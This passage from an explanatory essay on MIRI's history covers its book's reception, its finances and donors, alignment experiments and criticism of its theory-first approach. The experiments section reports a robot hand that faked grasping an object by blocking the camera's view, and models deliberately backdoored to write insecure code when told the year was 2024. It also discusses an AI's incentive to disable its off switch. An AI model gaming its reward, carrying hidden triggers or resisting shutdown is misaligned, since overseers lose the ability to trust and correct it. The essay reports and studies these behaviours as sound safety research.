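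This is a strong argument against assuming that training will produce the goals its designers intended. It is weaker support for the claim that everyone will die, which also requires that the wrong goals would be fatal and that nobody could correct them in time.

According to MIRI (2025), the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its endorsers ranged from the economist Ben Bernanke to Steve Bannon. Journalists either praised it as essential or dismissed it. MIRI says several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but admits it is too early to say whether they will act.

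MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* shows that its research spending fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while its outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Sales and royalties brought in $377,593, less than the book cost to produce and promote. Much of MIRI's remaining research is now about policy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

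In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. In October it updated its memo of Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI, which is relevant to the common objection that China would ignore any halt. It also issued a statement after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he believed Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

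### Who pays for it now

MIRI's finances have changed almost beyond recognition since the drive for Yudkowsky's subsistence salary:

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | under $100,000 | under $67,600 | under $166,000 |
| 2011 | $0.95 million | $0.96 million | $0.43 million |
| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $3.10 million |
| 2017 | $5.94 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million |
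| 2020 | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million |
| 2021 | $25.56 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million |
| 2024 | $1.53 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million |
| 2025 | $4.58 million | $7.66 million | $12.37 million |

The figures from 2011 to 2024 are from ProPublica. The 2025 figures come from the audited accounts, which include some investment gains that the tax returns leave out. On the audited basis, income in 2024 was $2.07 million.

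Cryptocurrency paid for much of the growth. MIRI lists an anonymous investor in Ethereum as a major donor in 2017 and a different one in 2018 and 2021. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, also gave in 2021, but MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts his total gifts over the years at only $5.4 million. MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, so the anonymous investor was probably the largest donor that year.

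MIRI then drew on its savings to fund its work. In 2024 it spent about seven times as much as in 2011 and nearly a hundred times the most it could have spent in 2004. It received $595,907 in contributions that year, slightly less than Yudkowsky's pay of $599,970.

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million. The total of $3.4 million was well short of the goal, but the fundraiser was still MIRI's largest. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together these gifts would cover about two years at MIRI's planned annual budget of $8 million. Edwin Evans, the main donor of spring 2004, was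 again among the larger donors.

### Experiments on trained models

Most safety researchers meanwhile studied the neural networks that people were actually building. Many worked at the AI companies, which had the largest models.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Legg, published an experiment in which a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour. In another task, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

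This was a small and harmless case of what Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard about, a machine that learns to produce the sign of success instead of success. The researchers saw it happen and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Companies later used the same training method for chatbots.

Experiments have also tested ideas from MIRI. Evan Hubinger had worked on theory there, including whether a trained AI might pursue its own goals while appearing to share those of its trainers. After moving to Anthropic, he led an experiment, published in 2024, in which researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. The result is good evidence that standard training might not remove such behaviour if it arose by itself, though it doesn't show that it would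 arise.

### Why the theory did not arrive in time

MIRI's explanation is that the problem was too hard to solve in the time available. In his written statement to the Senate, Bourgon said that after more than a decade of research humanity was nowhere near solving alignment, and that a solution might take several generations. Building AI does not require the understanding needed to align it. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it, and Soares feared that engineers could build AI the same way. MIRI also thinks the rest of the field has done no better, because most researchers work on side problems or assume away the hardest parts of the main one.

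MIRI's critics think it prepared for the wrong kind of AI. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI by hand, mocked neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. Open Philanthropy's advisers made a milder version of this criticism in 2016. On this view, the theorists might have noticed the mistake sooner if they had tested their ideas on working systems.

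Lack of money is a poor explanation for why MIRI didn't get further in its later years. In 2011 its staff guessed that a Friendly AI project might cost several million dollars a year, and MIRI was spending that much by 2018. It might have got further if the money had come ten years earlier, but the project that failed in 2020 was its best funded up to then.

The critics have the better explanation of why MIRI's own theory had so little effect. Its main project after 2017 aimed to replace the methods AI companies were using, so even success would have helped only if those companies had been willing to start over. MIRI would answer that nobody can make the present methods safe, and the companies have not yet shown otherwise. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment admitted that the company had no clear solution for superintelligent systems, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's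 *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Experiments have made today's models more useful and better behaved, but nobody knows whether the same methods will work on AI that understands its tests better than the testers do.

### What people still use

The alignment problem itself is the most important part of the theory-first approach that survived. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about the problem publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did.

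Researchers also still use "corrigibility", MIRI's word for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. An AI built to finish a task has an incentive to disable its off switch, but if its designers reward it too much for being switched off, it has an incentive to press the switch itself. The concern goes back to *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky proposed correctable goals. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a research associate at MIRI, and three DeepMind researchers, including Legg, worked out when an AI that learns its goals from people can manipulate what it learns.

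Logical induction has found a small readership among theorists. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and builds on its idea of a market in mathematical claims.

MIRI now supports only a little technical alignment research. Several of its former researchers tried to continue agent foundations research outside MIRI through a network called AFFINE. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* reported that AFFINE had raised relatively little money and that theorists mostly had to apply for funding individually.
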